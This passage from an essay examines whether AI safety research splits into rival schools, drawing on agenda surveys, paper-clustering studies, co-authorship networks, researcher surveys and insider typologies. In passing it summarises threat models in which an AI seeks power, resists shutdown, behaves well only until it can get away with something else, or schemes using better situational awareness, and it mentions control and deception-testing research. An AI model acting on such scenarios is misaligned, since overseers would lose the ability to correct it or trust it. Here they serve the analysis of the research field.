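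At least 18 entries have the average-case label, 10 the pessimistic one and 14 the worst-case one. These labels cut right across the headings. The worst-case agendas come from six of the seven:

- control, from black-box safety
- reverse engineering, from white-box safety
- tests for deception, from evaluations
- tiling agents, the study of how an AI could rewrite itself without changing its aims, from theory
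- debate, from "make AI solve it"
- guaranteed-safe AI, which aims for formal guarantees about what a system produces, from safety by construction

The three levels of optimism are more like positions in an argument than the seven types of method are, but they are still not schools. The middle level has no content of its own, since the compilers define it only as lying between the other two. Researchers may also prepare for a case they consider unlikely. And the worst-case group contains people who would disagree about a good deal. Control researchers run experiments on existing models, like the testers at the hypothetical foundation, while the study of tiling agents is the sort of work the provers would fund. Both groups plan for a hostile AI, but they may well differ on whether experiments with today's models can show how to handle one.

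The labels are also the compilers' guesses, and the researchers don't always agree with them. In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, Alex Altair objected that his agenda, on the foundations of agency, was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". He also rejected one of the problems the compilers thought it might solve, and put its staff at two, where they had written one to ten. One complaint doesn't show that most labels are wrong, but a mistake of one level is large on a three-level scale.

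Another set of labels comes from a list of 13 core problems by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 29 agendas that might help with the danger that a model's goals carry over wrongly to new situations, 26 with the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 24 with specifying human values. These three problems account for 79 of the 128 labels. No agenda addresses the worry that any plan capable of preventing an AI catastrophe might be too complicated for people to understand.

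The effective number of problems is 6.6, which is again close to Collins's range but is again no evidence of how many schools there are. An agenda can have several problem labels (the one on aligning AI with human practices and institutions has five), and people who work on different problems need not disagree. For example, a researcher who builds lie detectors can accept that human values are hard to specify.

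The compilers come closest to writing down premises in the long statement of assumptions that inoculation prompting and inference-time steering share. They wrote the statement once, for iterative alignment as a whole, and the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website repeats it on the pages of individual agendas. The wording is identical for that reason, not because the compilers examined two unlike techniques separately and found that their assumptions matched.

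The statement is still useful because it covers six entries: alignment during initial training, alignment after it, using existing models to align new ones, inoculation prompting, learning from examples in the prompt, and steering. If all six rest on the same assumptions, they are one position with 43 outputs, and the list shrinks from 74 entries to 69. To shrink it much further, somebody would have to write out the assumptions behind the other 68 in the same detail and ask the researchers whether they hold them. Most of those entries explain how the work is supposed to help, but few state as plainly what would have to be true about AI for it to succeed.

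### Other lists, other numbers

Arb wanted to help people look things up and help newcomers find their options, which is a good reason to have many narrow entries. Someone who wants to know about hidden messages in model outputs is better off with an entry on that topic than with a broad one on evaluations.

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that paid for the 74-item survey, had earlier offered $40 million in grants across 21 research areas under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Arb Research includes that announcement in its list. The two counts don't conflict, because the grant areas served a different purpose. A funder needs areas broad enough to attract several good applications each, and it can leave out whatever it does not want to pay for.

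The priorities that Casper and Mindermann drafted came out of a meeting that Singapore organized in May 2026 to encourage governments and companies to invest in safety research, so that it keeps up with AI's growing abilities. People seeking that investment have little reason to dwell on their disagreements. A list that contributors from rival companies and several governments can all sign is also likely to leave out anything that one side would reject, which makes it almost the opposite of a list of rival schools.

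Experience influences even a single author with no institution to please. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, warns that its list probably favours the areas its author knows best. The list begins with value learning (teaching an AI what people want), which has long been one of that centre's main subjects. The nearest equivalent in Arb's survey is an entry on assistance games, which has five of the survey's 772 outputs.

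Arb mentions 18 other reviews and taxonomies in its notes on method, but several don't list agendas. Some cover organizations, one reviews funders, and one is a guide to self-study. The lengths of such lists can't be compared directly, because an organization may pursue a dozen agendas and share any of them with a dozen other organizations.

A commenter on the Berkeley researcher's list, who had helped write a similar one the year before, suggested checking how well the two matched. That would test the categories better than drawing up another list. If two teams sorted the same 800 links without seeing each other's categories, the agendas that appeared in both versions would probably reflect real divisions in the field, not just the compilers' judgment.

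## Clusters found in texts and co-authorship

A second team would have to read a great deal to sort the same papers, whereas software can sort them in minutes. The Shallow Review found automatic grouping disappointing, but other researchers have relied on it. Three of the best-documented studies found five, four and two clusters. The numbers differ mainly because the researchers collected different material and chose different ways to divide it. None of the three studies was designed to find rival schools, and their methods would probably have missed them.

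### How software groups papers

Software turns each abstract into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar vectors, so an analyst can treat each paper as a point in space and measure the distance between any two. Many analysts then compress each vector to a few numbers, or to two if they want to draw a map. Compression distorts some of the distances, as any flat map of the Earth does.

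A clustering algorithm then divides the points into groups. In the most common one, k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The software places k centres among the points, assigns each paper to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. K-means produces k groups even if the papers are spread out evenly.

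To see why k is hard to choose, imagine six papers on a line, at positions 0, 1, 4, 5, 12 and 13. The usual measure of fit is the sum of the squared distances from each paper to its group's centre, and a smaller sum means tighter groups. With one group the sum is about 151. With two groups (the four papers on the left and the two on the right) it is 17.5, and with three pairs it is 1.5. With six groups it is zero, because every paper is its own centre.

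Adding groups never worsens the best possible fit, so fit alone can't determine how many groups to use. Analysts usually plot the sum against k and look for an "elbow", the point after which extra groups bring little improvement. In this example, the second group brings the largest drop, but the third removes more than nine tenths of what is left, so either two or three is defensible. With thousands of real abstracts, the curve tends to bend gradually, which leaves even more room for judgement.

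Some procedures set the number of groups automatically, but the analyst still has to choose other settings. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 abstracts about bias in AI, set the minimum cluster size at 20 abstracts, so a school that had published 15 papers could not have appeared as its own cluster.

A single study can also produce several counts, none of which is the number of divisions in the field. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed research on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. Their software found 20 clusters among 1,089 candidate papers, which helped them discard irrelevant subjects. People then read the remaining abstracts and narrowed the set to 281 papers. A different procedure found ten topics in these papers, and the two researchers merged the topics into seven broader framings.

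### Five clusters in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, applied k-means to 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints. For posts without an abstract they used the first few paragraphs. Each article became a vector of 768 numbers, and the team clustered these full vectors, using compression only to draw a map. They plotted the fit against k and settled on five clusters:

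- agent alignment (567 articles), about systems that act in an environment and usually learn by trial and error
- alignment foundations (988), about the basic concepts and formal theory
- tool alignment (593), about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- AI governance (383), about how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI
- value alignment (670), about working out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it

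(These sizes add up to 3,201, about 350 more than the two sources contain.)

The software produced the clusters, and the team chose their names after looking at who had published most in each. The team then checked the names against the most frequent words. Elsewhere in the same paper, the team calls agent alignment "reinforcement learning" and tool alignment "language modeling", which are names for techniques and may be more accurate.

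The author lists are good evidence that the clusters were not schools. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, ranking first in both foundations and value alignment. Paul Christiano was among the top five in tool alignment and value alignment. Armstrong could hardly have belonged to four rival schools at once, whereas a member of one school can write about several subjects.

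The five clusters were not clearly separated on the map either. Forum posts and preprints tended to occupy different regions, but Kirchner and colleagues described the transition between them as "fluent". The foundations cluster differed from the others mostly in being the oldest part of the field and in having a few very prolific authors. Its top five wrote up to 444 of its 988 articles, compared with at most 75 of 593 for the top five in tool alignment. A small group writing a great deal for one another is closer to a school than the other four clusters are, although the count doesn't show whether its members shared premises or trained successors.

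The team tried other clustering methods, got stable results from repeated runs of k-means, and found that the results held when they added newer preprints. This makes it unlikely that the five clusters were a chance result of one run. But a procedure can divide a continuous field in the same five places every time, so stability is weak evidence that the field has five parts. The researchers say that their choice of k was partly subjective, and that articles in one cluster need not share a method or a research agenda.

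Kirchner's team collected its data in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the field has changed a lot since then. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% of the safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. These percentages work out at about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The share fell because safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers and the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the fall is not evidence of consolidation. The conferences are also a poor place to look for this work, since Kirchner's team found that theorists mostly published on the Alignment Forum.

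### Four clusters of terms

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, added some influential preprints, and left out forum posts. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidate papers.

They also grouped terms, using software that linked two terms whenever both occurred in the same title or abstract. It found four clusters of closely linked terms. The largest contained words about people and society, such as trust and accountability. The others covered safe reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning within limits), supervised learning (mostly classifying data correctly despite noise), and attacks on neural networks and defences against them. One abstract can contain terms from all four clusters, so the clusters don't divide papers or researchers into four groups.

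The search terms strongly influenced the result. The database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. Noise and outliers in data were the most common type of risk in the collection, but would probably be rare on the Alignment Forum. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that AI safety is broader than the risk of human extinction, and their collection supports that. It is much less useful for finding divisions among people who worry about extinction. The paper also sorts risks into eight types, another reason not to give the number four much weight.

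### Two groups chosen in advance

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who writes with whom. Their paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, starts from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept papers that matched at least one keyword and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442.

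A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within safety or within ethics.

To test whether chance could explain this, Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are randomized versions of the network. The first keeps everyone's co-authors but shuffles the group labels at random. The second keeps each author's number of ties but picks new co-authors at random. They ran each model 1,000 times and found that chance was very unlikely to produce a figure as high as theirs. With two groups of similar size, random labels would put only about half of the ties within a group.

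The separation is real, but the 83.1% figure may not describe most of the authors. Just over half of the 4,564 regular authors (2,328) had the mixed label. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. These two figures give exactly 83.1% overall if every tie is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, with no separate category for mixed authors. The calculation therefore seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the regular authors.

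The study's other main finding is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The detailed results give this figure for authors instead. The best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowers the figure only to 86.4%, because a few prolific people lie on most of the short chains however the authors are labelled.

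The chains also give little support to the idea of two close-knit communities. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. But they connect only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be linked this closely than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher.

Roytburg and Miller set the number of groups at two by writing two keyword lists, then measured how separate the groups were. If they had split privacy off from ethics and written a third list, they would have had three groups, probably with a majority of ties within each, because people mostly write papers with colleagues who work on the same subject. They also clustered the same collection by text, with the number of clusters set at ten. Since they chose both numbers themselves, neither result shows how many communities the field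 has.

### Comparing five, four and two

| Study | Material | What it grouped | Groups | What determined the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Forum posts and preprints up to 2022 | Articles | 5 | The researchers' reading of a plot |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers up to 2023 | Terms | 4 | Mapping software and its settings |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 conference papers, 2020–2025 | Authors | 2 | Two lists of keywords |

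These answers don't contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions. Only reinforcement learning is clearly a cluster of its own in both of the first two studies. The foundations cluster has no counterpart among the four sets of terms, as expected from a collection without forum posts. Governance was one of the five clusters inside alignment in 2022, but "AI governance" is on Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics keywords, so the same article could count as alignment in one study and as ethics in another.

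The counts of five and four clusters both fall within Collins's range. They are no better evidence for his law than the agenda survey's seven headings, because researchers who want to describe and name every cluster have a good reason to prefer a small number.

### Why rivals can look alike

Opponents who write about the same technique tend to share a cluster. The software that Kirchner's team used makes this more likely, because its developers trained it to give similar vectors to papers that cite each other, and critics usually have to cite the papers they criticize.

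*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. A language model scored each paper separately on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The study calls papers that engage closely but do little to combine those concerns "radical confrontation", and papers that do both "critical bridging".

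Methods for teaching a system what people want appear in 37.5% of the confrontational papers and 25.4% of the bridging ones, but in about 10% of papers that ignore the other field. Arguments about how to describe catastrophic risk appear in about 44% of both the confrontational and the bridging papers. A program that sorted these papers by subject would therefore tend to group the confrontational papers with the bridging ones.

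The two fields' abstracts have also become more alike over the years. This may mean researchers' interests are converging, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may simply be making everyone's prose more similar.

The 2026 study found that about 95% of the papers do not engage with the other field in any depth, and only 32 count as confrontational. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field at all. Schools argue against their rivals, so on this evidence safety and ethics look more like neighbouring specialties than like two schools. However, the study covered only formal papers, and people may argue on social media and forums instead. It also assumed the division into two fields, as Roytburg and Miller did.

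Most of this work concerns the border between safety and ethics, and much less of it covers divisions within alignment. The three concepts of alignment from Jha and colleagues, introduced earlier, are doing the task reliably, avoiding harm to society, and not taking over the world. One of their examples is work that stops a language model from making things up. This helps with misinformation, but it may worry people who fear a takeover, because a model with a more accurate view of its situation could scheme more effectively. Clustering papers by their abstracts would miss this disagreement, since both groups would find the paper in the same cluster.

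They also argue that numbers like Roytburg and Miller's can show that two communities are insular but not that their aims conflict. That seems right. They think researchers must work out what the disagreements are before anyone can measure them, and they don't count how many people hold each concept.

Abstracts are a poor source for researchers' premises about the future of AI. When Dönmez and Falenska's annotators recorded the alignment target of each of the 281 papers, the most common label was "underspecified". If authors don't state their aim in the abstract, they are even less likely to state these premises there.

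Co-authorship is better evidence of who can work together, but it is also ambiguous. A co-authorship network would show the testers and provers at the hypothetical foundation as one group, because some of them write papers together. Two testers at competing companies might never write a paper together because their employers keep results secret. Two people may also lack a tie because they disagree or have never met.

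### A study that could find schools

A better study would record what researchers think of the work they cite. It would start by collecting papers, forum posts and replies from people who regularly answer one another. Two readers would then independently give each citation one of at least four labels: the author builds on the cited work, mentions it neutrally, criticizes a detail, or rejects its premise. The last two have to be separate because colleagues in the same school routinely correct each other's mistakes. At the foundation, a tester who finds an error in another tester's lie detector is helping the project, while a prover who writes that we can't learn anything about much stronger AI from lie detectors is rejecting its premise.

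The next step would be to look for groups of people with approving links inside them and hostile links between them. *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (Traag and Bruggeman, 2008) presents a procedure for this and applies it to countries, treating alliances as friendly links and disputes as hostile ones. For 1993 to 2001, the procedure divided the world into six blocs. Researchers could apply the same idea to citations, provided they reported how the number of groups changed with the procedure's settings.

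A null model would be useful here too. The analyst could leave every citation in place, shuffle the labels, and run the procedure again. There would be no sign of schools unless the real labels produced a clearer division than the shuffled ones. Even then, the groups would only be candidates, and somebody would have to check whether their students carried on the argument.

*Mesoscopic analysis of online social networks* (2014) reports that friendly links alone revealed most of the groups in the networks it covers and that hostile links added little, though this may not hold for other kinds of network. But friendly links can't show whether two groups oppose or ignore each other. This matters when counting schools, because groups that ignore each other are probably separate specialties rather than rival schools.

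The main practical difficulty is that formal papers are rarely openly hostile. Only 32 of more than 3,500 were confrontational, so a study of conference proceedings would have very little to work with, and the forum posts and replies would be essential. Labelling is also hard. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores against their own, initial agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They were scoring whole papers, and a single citation gives a reader much less information.

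## Opinion surveys and interviews: whether beliefs divide into camps

Another way to look for schools is to ask researchers what they believe about the future of AI. Studies that did this found plenty of disagreement, even among people who work on AI safety, but did not establish whether alignment researchers divide into separate groups. Most reached too few alignment researchers, or only some kinds of them. The one that reports two opposing worldviews looked for patterns among statements rather than among respondents.

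### Correlated answers and separate people

Suppose ten people rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first is that we can always turn AI off, and the second is that people exaggerate its catastrophic risks. The ten pairs of answers are:

1–1, 1–2, 2–1, 2–2, 3–3, 3–3, 4–4, 4–5, 5–4, 5–5

For each statement, two people choose each answer, so opinion is spread evenly across the scale. The two sets of answers are also closely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.9. A coefficient of 1 would mean that they rise in perfect step, and 0 that they show no tendency to rise together.

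If we remove the two people in the middle, the other eight form two groups of four with nobody between them, and the correlation is still exactly 0.9. It doesn't change because those two gave the average answer to both statements, and people who do that don't affect the coefficient. A strong correlation is therefore as consistent with a smooth spectrum as with two camps.

Šimon Kucharský and Ingmar Visser make the same distinction in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, separating methods that look for clusters of respondents from methods that look for clusters of questionnaire items. Correlations can also hide groups. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, 200 simulated respondents of four unrelated types still gave answers that fitted a single scale perfectly.

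Researchers who study American voters distinguish several meanings of division. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson asked whether opinions had become more spread out, whether they had clustered around two positions, whether views on different issues had become more closely linked, and whether groups such as Republicans and Democrats had moved apart. The answers can differ. For example, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) reported in *Partisans without constraint* that Americans' attitudes had become no more variable over two or three decades, although voters had become more partisan.

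### The two worldviews in Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) makes the most direct claim that AI experts hold two opposing worldviews. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements that Field drew from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

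| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
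| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

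Field then linked statements whose answers had a correlation of at least 0.25. People who saw future AIs as tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. Field calls this worldview "AI as controllable tool". The other worldview, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines belief in self-preservation drives with concern about catastrophe.

These are clusters of statements, and the links between the statements can be weak. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The percentages also show that many people agreed with parts of both worldviews. Field puts "risks are overstated" in one and "researchers should be concerned" in the other, but 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both, because the two figures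 add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

The spread of answers also doesn't show whether beliefs divide into camps. The standard deviation for "risks are overstated" is 1.19. It would be 2 if half the respondents had answered 1 and half 5, so the sample did not split evenly between the extremes. But the standard deviation would be 1 if half had answered 2 and half 4, so two milder camps remain possible.

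Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which could also explain the gap. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages on AI or the dangers of technology, and none had a clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of Field's explanation, but the result doesn't support it.

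The survey's main weakness for counting schools is its sample. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be eight people if the career question had 86 answers, as the published percentages suggest. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Seven or eight people are too few to show how many schools alignment has, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The survey is more informative about how safety researchers differ from other AI researchers. The two groups disagree sharply about the off switch but hardly at all about whether safety work wastes time.

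Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI that can do AI research. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher said that managers encourage discussion of the subject, whereas academics fear losing their funding. This would fit Collins's view that separate sources of income keep rival positions apart. But the difference may also arise because academics who already see a clear path leave universities to join the companies.

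### What kind of premise divides the sides

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025 and since revised), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features scientists and technology executives. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into conclusions and five kinds of premise: facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. When a pair conflicted, they used software to look for the premises that caused the conflict.

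About 40% of these root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% facts and 11% values. Facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks that no one can control a superintelligence permanently and that people would get no second chance after a failure. Their disagreement resembles OpenAI's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

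Researchers can in principle settle questions of cause and effect with evidence, but some of that evidence may come too late. For example, testing whether people would recover from losing control of a superintelligence would require risking that loss of control. A dispute like this could keep researchers divided into two schools for a long time, even if they all wanted the same outcome.

The figure for values may be too low, because speakers often leave their values unstated. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values from the rest of the argument. Koçak and colleagues reply that another project, in which opposing experts debated for months, also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs.

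The study can't establish how many sides there are, because it compared optimists with pessimists from the start. It does show that people on the same side often have different reasons. The software found 70 causal mechanisms behind the guests' views on existential risk, 38 on one side and 32 on the other. There were 106 pessimistic conclusions, but one of the main pessimistic mechanisms, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning by 12 speakers. The podcast's guests include investors and neuroscientists, so the study covers public argument more than alignment research.

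### Disagreement among safety researchers

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some additions, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Six thought reverse-engineering neural networks was among the most promising research, and two were against it. Not everyone discussed every question, so the remaining experts weren't necessarily undecided. McLean concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders might think.

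The interviews ended in February 2024 and some of the forecasts are out of date, but the interviews still show how people combined opinions. Adam Gleave, for example, doubted that companies could keep scaling up language models until they reached human-level AI, but he defended the AI takeover scenario. If many people mix their answers like this, they won't split into the same two groups on every question. Seventeen interviews are too few to tell how common such mixing was.

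McLean's interviews also left out one of the groups most likely to be a distinct school, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization of Yudkowsky and Soares. McLean approached members of MIRI, but none was available. Many interviewees criticized MIRI, as one would expect if it were a rival school, but the interviews don't include a response from MIRI.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) had a larger sample of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them recruited through posts on LessWrong. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory, and they correctly predicted that their colleagues would share these preferences. They were worse at predicting each other's beliefs. Most did not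 expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. An insider who divides the field into camps could easily make a similar mistake. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could search them for groups of respondents.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Nine people put it at 70% or more, part of a smaller second cluster of high estimates that might be a camp. But respondents also disagreed about what the question covered, and some would not call it disempowerment if AI ran the world according to human values. Those who expected AGI sooner gave slightly higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so people's timelines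 were a poor guide to their risk estimates.

*We made a map of the doom debate*, published in May 2026 by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues as part of a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, presents the debate as a tree of questions, such as whether AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely and whether the danger comes from one dominant system or several. Users enter their own probabilities on a website, which calculates which differences contribute most to the gap between two people's overall estimates. Agreeing on one question can widen that gap. If a pessimist is more hopeful than an optimist on one question, adopting the optimist's answer to it will make the pessimist more pessimistic overall.

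The map doesn't survey anyone's opinions, and its ready-made worldviews are AI-generated guesses at what famous people think. In the comments on *We made a map of the doom debate*, one reader thought it irrelevant whether the AI understands that a catastrophe is possible, and wanted questions about the speed of AI progress and the future of current alignment techniques. Someone conceded in reply that parts of the tree would be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others". According to *Are we locked into p doom*, by a member of the project, several members had built their own trees. If alignment researchers disagree about which questions matter, a fixed list of statements like Field's could miss a school.

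### Whom to ask, and what

A survey of schools of thought would have to start from a list of people who do alignment research, regardless of employer. The list would include the MIRI researchers missing from McLean's interviews and people unlikely to attend the 2026 meeting. One critic estimated that the meeting's guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk.

Surveys can easily miss small schools. If a school had 5% of the field's researchers, a random sample of 59 would contain about three of them, and finding about twenty would take a sample of 400. A method that needs fewer respondents is to invite extra people from small groups and give each of their answers less weight in the totals. The survey could also ask respondents to suggest people who disagree with them, as Field and colleagues did for their interviews. This would help find missing schools but not estimate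 their size.

Questions about priorities are not enough to show whether beliefs divide into camps, because people can choose different priorities without disagreeing about any premise. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of safety and security research. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each chose their three main concerns from 24 risks, and even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%. One of the 59 people at the 2026 meeting considered all the listed risks extremely important and voted mainly for the neglected ones.

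The survey should instead ask about premises, such as whether success with today's models tells us much about far more capable ones, and whether people could recover from a first serious failure. The wording should be tested beforehand. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a 2026 report by a group that wants AI to show compassion to all sentient beings, describes two opposing camps on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. But some voters seem to have compared the attention the community gives this suffering with the amount of suffering, and others with how little most people care about it, so the split may come partly from two readings of "neglects". CaML also could not distinguish neutral voters from unsure ones, so a better form would offer "neutral", "don't know" and "this is the wrong question" as separate answers.

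To identify schools, the survey would also need to include questions about whose premises respondents reject, who taught them, and whether their own students have continued the argument.

The analysis should then group people. *Identifying opinion-based groups from survey data* (MacCarron, Maher and Quayle, 2020) does this by linking respondents who give enough of the same answers. Psychologists also use taxometric analysis, a family of tests, to check whether people form distinct categories or lie along a continuum. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in research on autism, ADHD and language disorders. As a null model, analysts could simulate respondents who lie on a smooth spectrum, with the same correlations between answers as in the real data, and see whether the procedure finds just as many groups.

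A good survey of the hypothetical foundation's staff should find two groups. If most of them fell in the middle, the testers and provers would just be the two ends of a spectrum.

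## Camps named by insiders, tested as schools

Several insiders have named the camps in AI safety without surveying anyone. They found between one and five groups and divided the field in different ways. Most of these groups look more like sets of colleagues with similar opinions than like schools. The best candidate for a school is the group around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and most of the others oppose it over the same premise.

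### Ngo's five clusters

Richard Ngo, whose grid of research types appears in the agenda survey, also divided alignment researchers by how they think about AI risk. In *Five clusters of alignment researchers* he names thirteen people as central members:

- MIRI (Yudkowsky, Soares): they think catastrophe is very likely. They expect AIs with very different goals to seek power and resist shutdown, and expect some to behave well only until they can get away with something else. Their work is very unlike mainstream machine learning.
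- structural risk (Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch): they also think catastrophe more likely than not, but they worry about whole systems, such as many AIs interacting, or pressures outside training that favour dangerous AI.
- Constellation (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky), named after a shared office: they are more optimistic than the first two clusters. They worry about AIs that seek power, and their work is more speculative than mainstream machine learning.
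- prosaic (Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever): they run experiments, expect larger models to keep getting more capable, and tend to distrust theoretical arguments. They generally expect powerful AI soon.
- mainstream (Scott Aaronson, David Bau): they are the closest to ordinary machine learning. They prefer research that is valuable in many situations to research planned around one particular disaster, and usually worry more about misuse than about AI with the wrong goals.

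The list is undated but probably comes from 2023. Aaronson began working on AI safety only in mid-2022, and Sutskever became joint head of an alignment team at OpenAI in July 2023.

Ngo had a gut feeling that the clusters were about the same size. That would make their effective number five, but nobody counted the members. He also warned that any such division is "inherently very lossy" and asked readers not to overemphasize the differences.

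The clusters differ in several ways. Researchers in the MIRI and structural risk clusters agree that catastrophe is likely but disagree about the cause. The Constellation cluster worries about a similar cause to MIRI's, but the two disagree about how likely catastrophe is. The mainstream cluster is defined largely by how close its work is to ordinary machine learning rather than by an opinion about AI risk, so someone who does research like Bau's and has concerns like Krueger's would fit in two clusters.

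*A simple alignment typology*, by another insider, also sorts views into five groups, arranged by optimism: sceptics, humanists, empiricists, rationalists and fatalists. The empiricists, who would accept some progress in AI's abilities in order to learn by trial and error, resemble Ngo's prosaic cluster. But neither the sceptics, who don't expect artificial general intelligence any time soon, nor Ngo's structural risk cluster has an obvious counterpart on the other list.

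### Orthodox and Reform

In *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 blog post, Scott Aaronson divided the field into two camps and named them after branches of Judaism. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was then almost halfway through a year at OpenAI. He called Yudkowsky and MIRI Orthodox and counted himself as Reform, along with what he believed was a large fraction of the researchers in universities and companies.

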